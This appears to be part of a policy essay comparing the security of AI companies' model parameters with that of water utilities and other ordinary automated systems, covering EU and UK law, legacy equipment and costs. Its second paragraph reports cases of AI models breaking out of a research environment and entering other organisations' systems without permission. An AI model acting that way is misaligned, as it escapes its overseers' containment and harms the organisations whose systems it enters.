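The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to protect them from theft, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure the parameters of unreleased models. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, described five levels of protection for a model's parameters, from stopping amateurs to stopping the most capable states. They thought the highest level would take years to reach and need help from governments. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a standard meant to stop most criminal groups but not the most capable state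 attackers.

A small water utility faces no comparable expectations, but this is weak evidence that it is worse protected, because publishing a security plan does not make a company secure. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, lists recent cases in which OpenAI's models broke out of a research environment and into another AI company's systems, and Anthropic's models entered several organisations' live systems without permission. Containing a model is a different task from keeping thieves out, but these failures still suggest that the companies' controls were not tight.

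AI companies and water utilities also have different things to lose. A thief who copies a model's parameters can keep them forever. A utility has to keep water flowing, and its staff can often do that by turning valves by hand while they repair a controller. An attack on one small town's water normally affects only that town, so it may be reasonable for the town to spend far less on security than an AI company does. That argument is weaker when attackers can use the same weakness against a hundred towns in a month.

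No fair comparison yet exists between the security of ordinary automated systems and that of AI companies. Britain's GovAssure scheme could serve as a model for one. Government departments assess their most important systems against a common framework, and independent reviewers check the answers. Reviewers checked 58 systems in the scheme's first year. If they used the same framework at AI companies, banks and water utilities, allowing for what each has to protect, the results would show whether ordinary systems are less secure.

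### Security laws that do not mention intelligence

The main objection to the fourth premise is that several laws already require ordinary products to be secure. These laws apply based on whether a product connects to a network or has moving parts, so a manufacturer cannot avoid them by arguing that its software is not AI.

| Law | What it covers | When its main security duties start | What it largely misses |
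|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Hardware and software products that connect to another device or network | 11 December 2027 | Products sold before that date |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines and their control software | 20 January 2027 | Machines sold before that date |
| UK connected-product rules | Consumer devices that can connect to the internet or a network | 29 April 2024 | Industrial equipment and most ordinary computers |

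The British rules are the simplest. A manufacturer may not give every unit the same easily guessed password, must tell people how to report a security flaw, and must say how long it will supply security updates. It can choose a very short update period as long as it discloses it.

The Cyber Resilience Act goes much further and will require manufacturers to sell products without known flaws that attackers could exploit, choose secure default settings, and repair new flaws for a support period that is normally at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are using a flaw in its product has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a full notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

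The Act's reporting duty applies to products of any age, but Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that a product sold before 11 December 2027 is generally exempt from the other duties unless somebody substantially modifies it later. The duty to repair flaws ends when the manufacturer stops supporting a product, but the reporting duty continues. A company may therefore have to tell the authorities that attackers are breaking into its old controllers without having to fix the flaws that let them in.

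The Act covers products on the market, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*. A benefit agency that writes software for its own use is not selling a product, so the Act would probably cover the operating system and database the agency buys but not the program it writes to calculate payments.

In January 2026, machine makers asked the Commission to delay the Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity rules until December 2027. They complained in CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) that the technical standards would not be ready until late 2026. The EU accepted a similar complaint when it postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. But Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta*, a Spanish trade article, still gives January 2027 as the start date for machines, which will have to keep evidence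 of every change to their safety software.

The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act also moved the rules for AI in machines into the Machinery Regulation. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write these rules, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). A factory press with no AI will therefore have to resist tampering about a year and a half before the deadline for the AI rules, which is the reverse of what the critics would expect.

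American law on water security is also neutral about technology. Since 2018 it has required water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess the risks to their "electronic, computer, or other automated systems", which covers even the simplest pump controller. The exempt systems make up 81% of all community water systems but serve only 7% of the customers. Checking is weak because utilities certify their own assessments. In March 2023 the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems, but it withdrew the instruction that October after opponents argued in court that it had no power to issue it.

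The law does address the security of ordinary systems, but critics can say that it arrived late in Europe, does not cover most equipment already installed, and relies heavily on self-certification by American water utilities.

### Why the weaknesses last

Much of the weak security is due to the age of the equipment. Designers of older industrial equipment did not expect anyone to connect it to the internet, and it often cannot run modern security software. Owners are also slow to replace it. If controllers last 20 years and owners replace a twentieth of them each year, then five years after the Cyber Resilience Act takes full effect, three quarters of the controllers in use will still be older than its rules.

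GovAssure, the British government's cyber security review scheme, left out legacy systems because many of the security measures it recommends would not work on them. As a result, the government had no detailed picture of how vulnerable those systems were. The National Audit Office does not suggest that anyone considered them too simple to check.

Money matters at least as much. Suppose a security specialist costs $120,000 a year. That is 12 cents per customer for a utility with a million customers, but about $36 per customer for one with 3,300. The small utility must also meet legal standards for clean water, which Hinchman reports can take priority in its budget. The federal government may soon offer less help, because its 2027 budget request for infrastructure assessments and related security work is about 58% of the 2026 level. Some British departments have also cut back their security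 programmes since January 2023 to pay for other priorities, and in 2023–24 one in three central government security jobs was either vacant or filled by temporary staff.

Sellers have little financial reason to make their products more secure. In a hypothetical case, spending $15 more on each controller would save the buyer an average of $40 in losses from attacks. But the manufacturer bears none of those losses, and a buyer who can't tell a secure controller from an insecure one will choose the cheaper one. If attackers use a hijacked home router against strangers, the buyer may not bear the loss either. Economists have described this problem since the early 2000s, and the British and European rules are a direct response to it. The audits of water systems and old government software did not measure how much of the weakness they found comes from this problem.

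Evidence that people neglect security because a system seems simple is much harder to find. The closest evidence is the National Audit Office's finding that departments' leaders did not always see how security affected their goals, and that their senior boards often had no digital expert. That finding is about inattention to computers in general. It is plausible that someone who installs a pump controller doesn't think of it as a computer and so never considers its password, but none of the audits tested this.

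Two facts count against the critics' explanation. First, governments have long worried about these systems, even though money and checking were limited. GAO put the security of critical infrastructure on its list of high-risk problems in 2003, and Britain named cyber attack a top threat in 2010 and then spent hundreds of millions of pounds on the problem. Second, many of the weakest systems are complex. The 59-year-old Treasury system on GAO's list is hard to replace partly because few people still understand the languages it uses.

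Electricity provides the best test of whether oversight follows apparent intelligence or expected harm. American power companies use much the same sort of controllers as waterworks, and those controllers seem no more intelligent, but the power network has had binding security standards since 2008. According to the Congressional Research Service, an attack on electricity transmission could affect several states, while an attack on a water system normally affects one community. If Congress had ignored simple machines, it would have neglected both industries, so its different treatment of them suggests that it considered the size of a possible disaster.

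Researchers could test the explanation more directly by asking utility staff how much each piece of equipment seems like a computer to them, then checking whether the staff had changed its password. The researchers would need to compare utilities with similar budgets and equipment of similar age.

### Advanced models and old equipment

Attackers can use an advanced AI model to find weaknesses in ordinary software, so in security, attention to advanced AI overlaps with attention to ordinary systems, although the critics treat the two as competing. The incidents CERT-EU lists are evidence of this ability, since OpenAI's models combined several flaws, including one that nobody had previously known about. In May 2026, experts told American lawmakers that AI was making it easier to attack water systems, according to E&E News' *AI-fueled cyberattacks threaten water sector, experts say*.

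Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 1 in 50 chance that attackers use an advanced model against many water systems at once, a 1 in 10 chance that such an attack succeeds, and a loss of $10 billion if it does. The expected harm is then $20 million a year.

1/50 × 1/10 × $10 billion = $20 million a year

Better safeguards on the model might halve the first probability, and better controllers might halve the second. Either measure would save $10 million a year on its own but only $5 million once the other is in place, so a government cannot value one without knowing whether it has the other. It also makes little sense to ask whether the $20 million is harm from advanced AI or from ordinary systems.

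Defenders can use the same models. In August 2025 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The entrants found 18 previously unknown flaws in real programs and wrote repairs for 11 of them. A company that can send its customers an update overnight may gain more from these tools than its attackers do.

Owners of old equipment are in a worse position, because finding a flaw does not help them if nobody will fix it. If 42 of every 100 known flaws have no fix and a model doubles the number of known flaws, 84 will have no fix unless manufacturers also produce fixes faster. Utilities also have to install the fixes that exist, and many already struggle to do so.

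AI has probably not yet changed much for the worst-protected systems, because their owners have left simpler ways in. Udinmwen reports that attackers on water systems often don't bother exploiting complicated flaws. After the July attacks, CISA's first advice was to disconnect controllers from the internet and change their default passwords. Both steps would have been good advice before advanced AI models existed.
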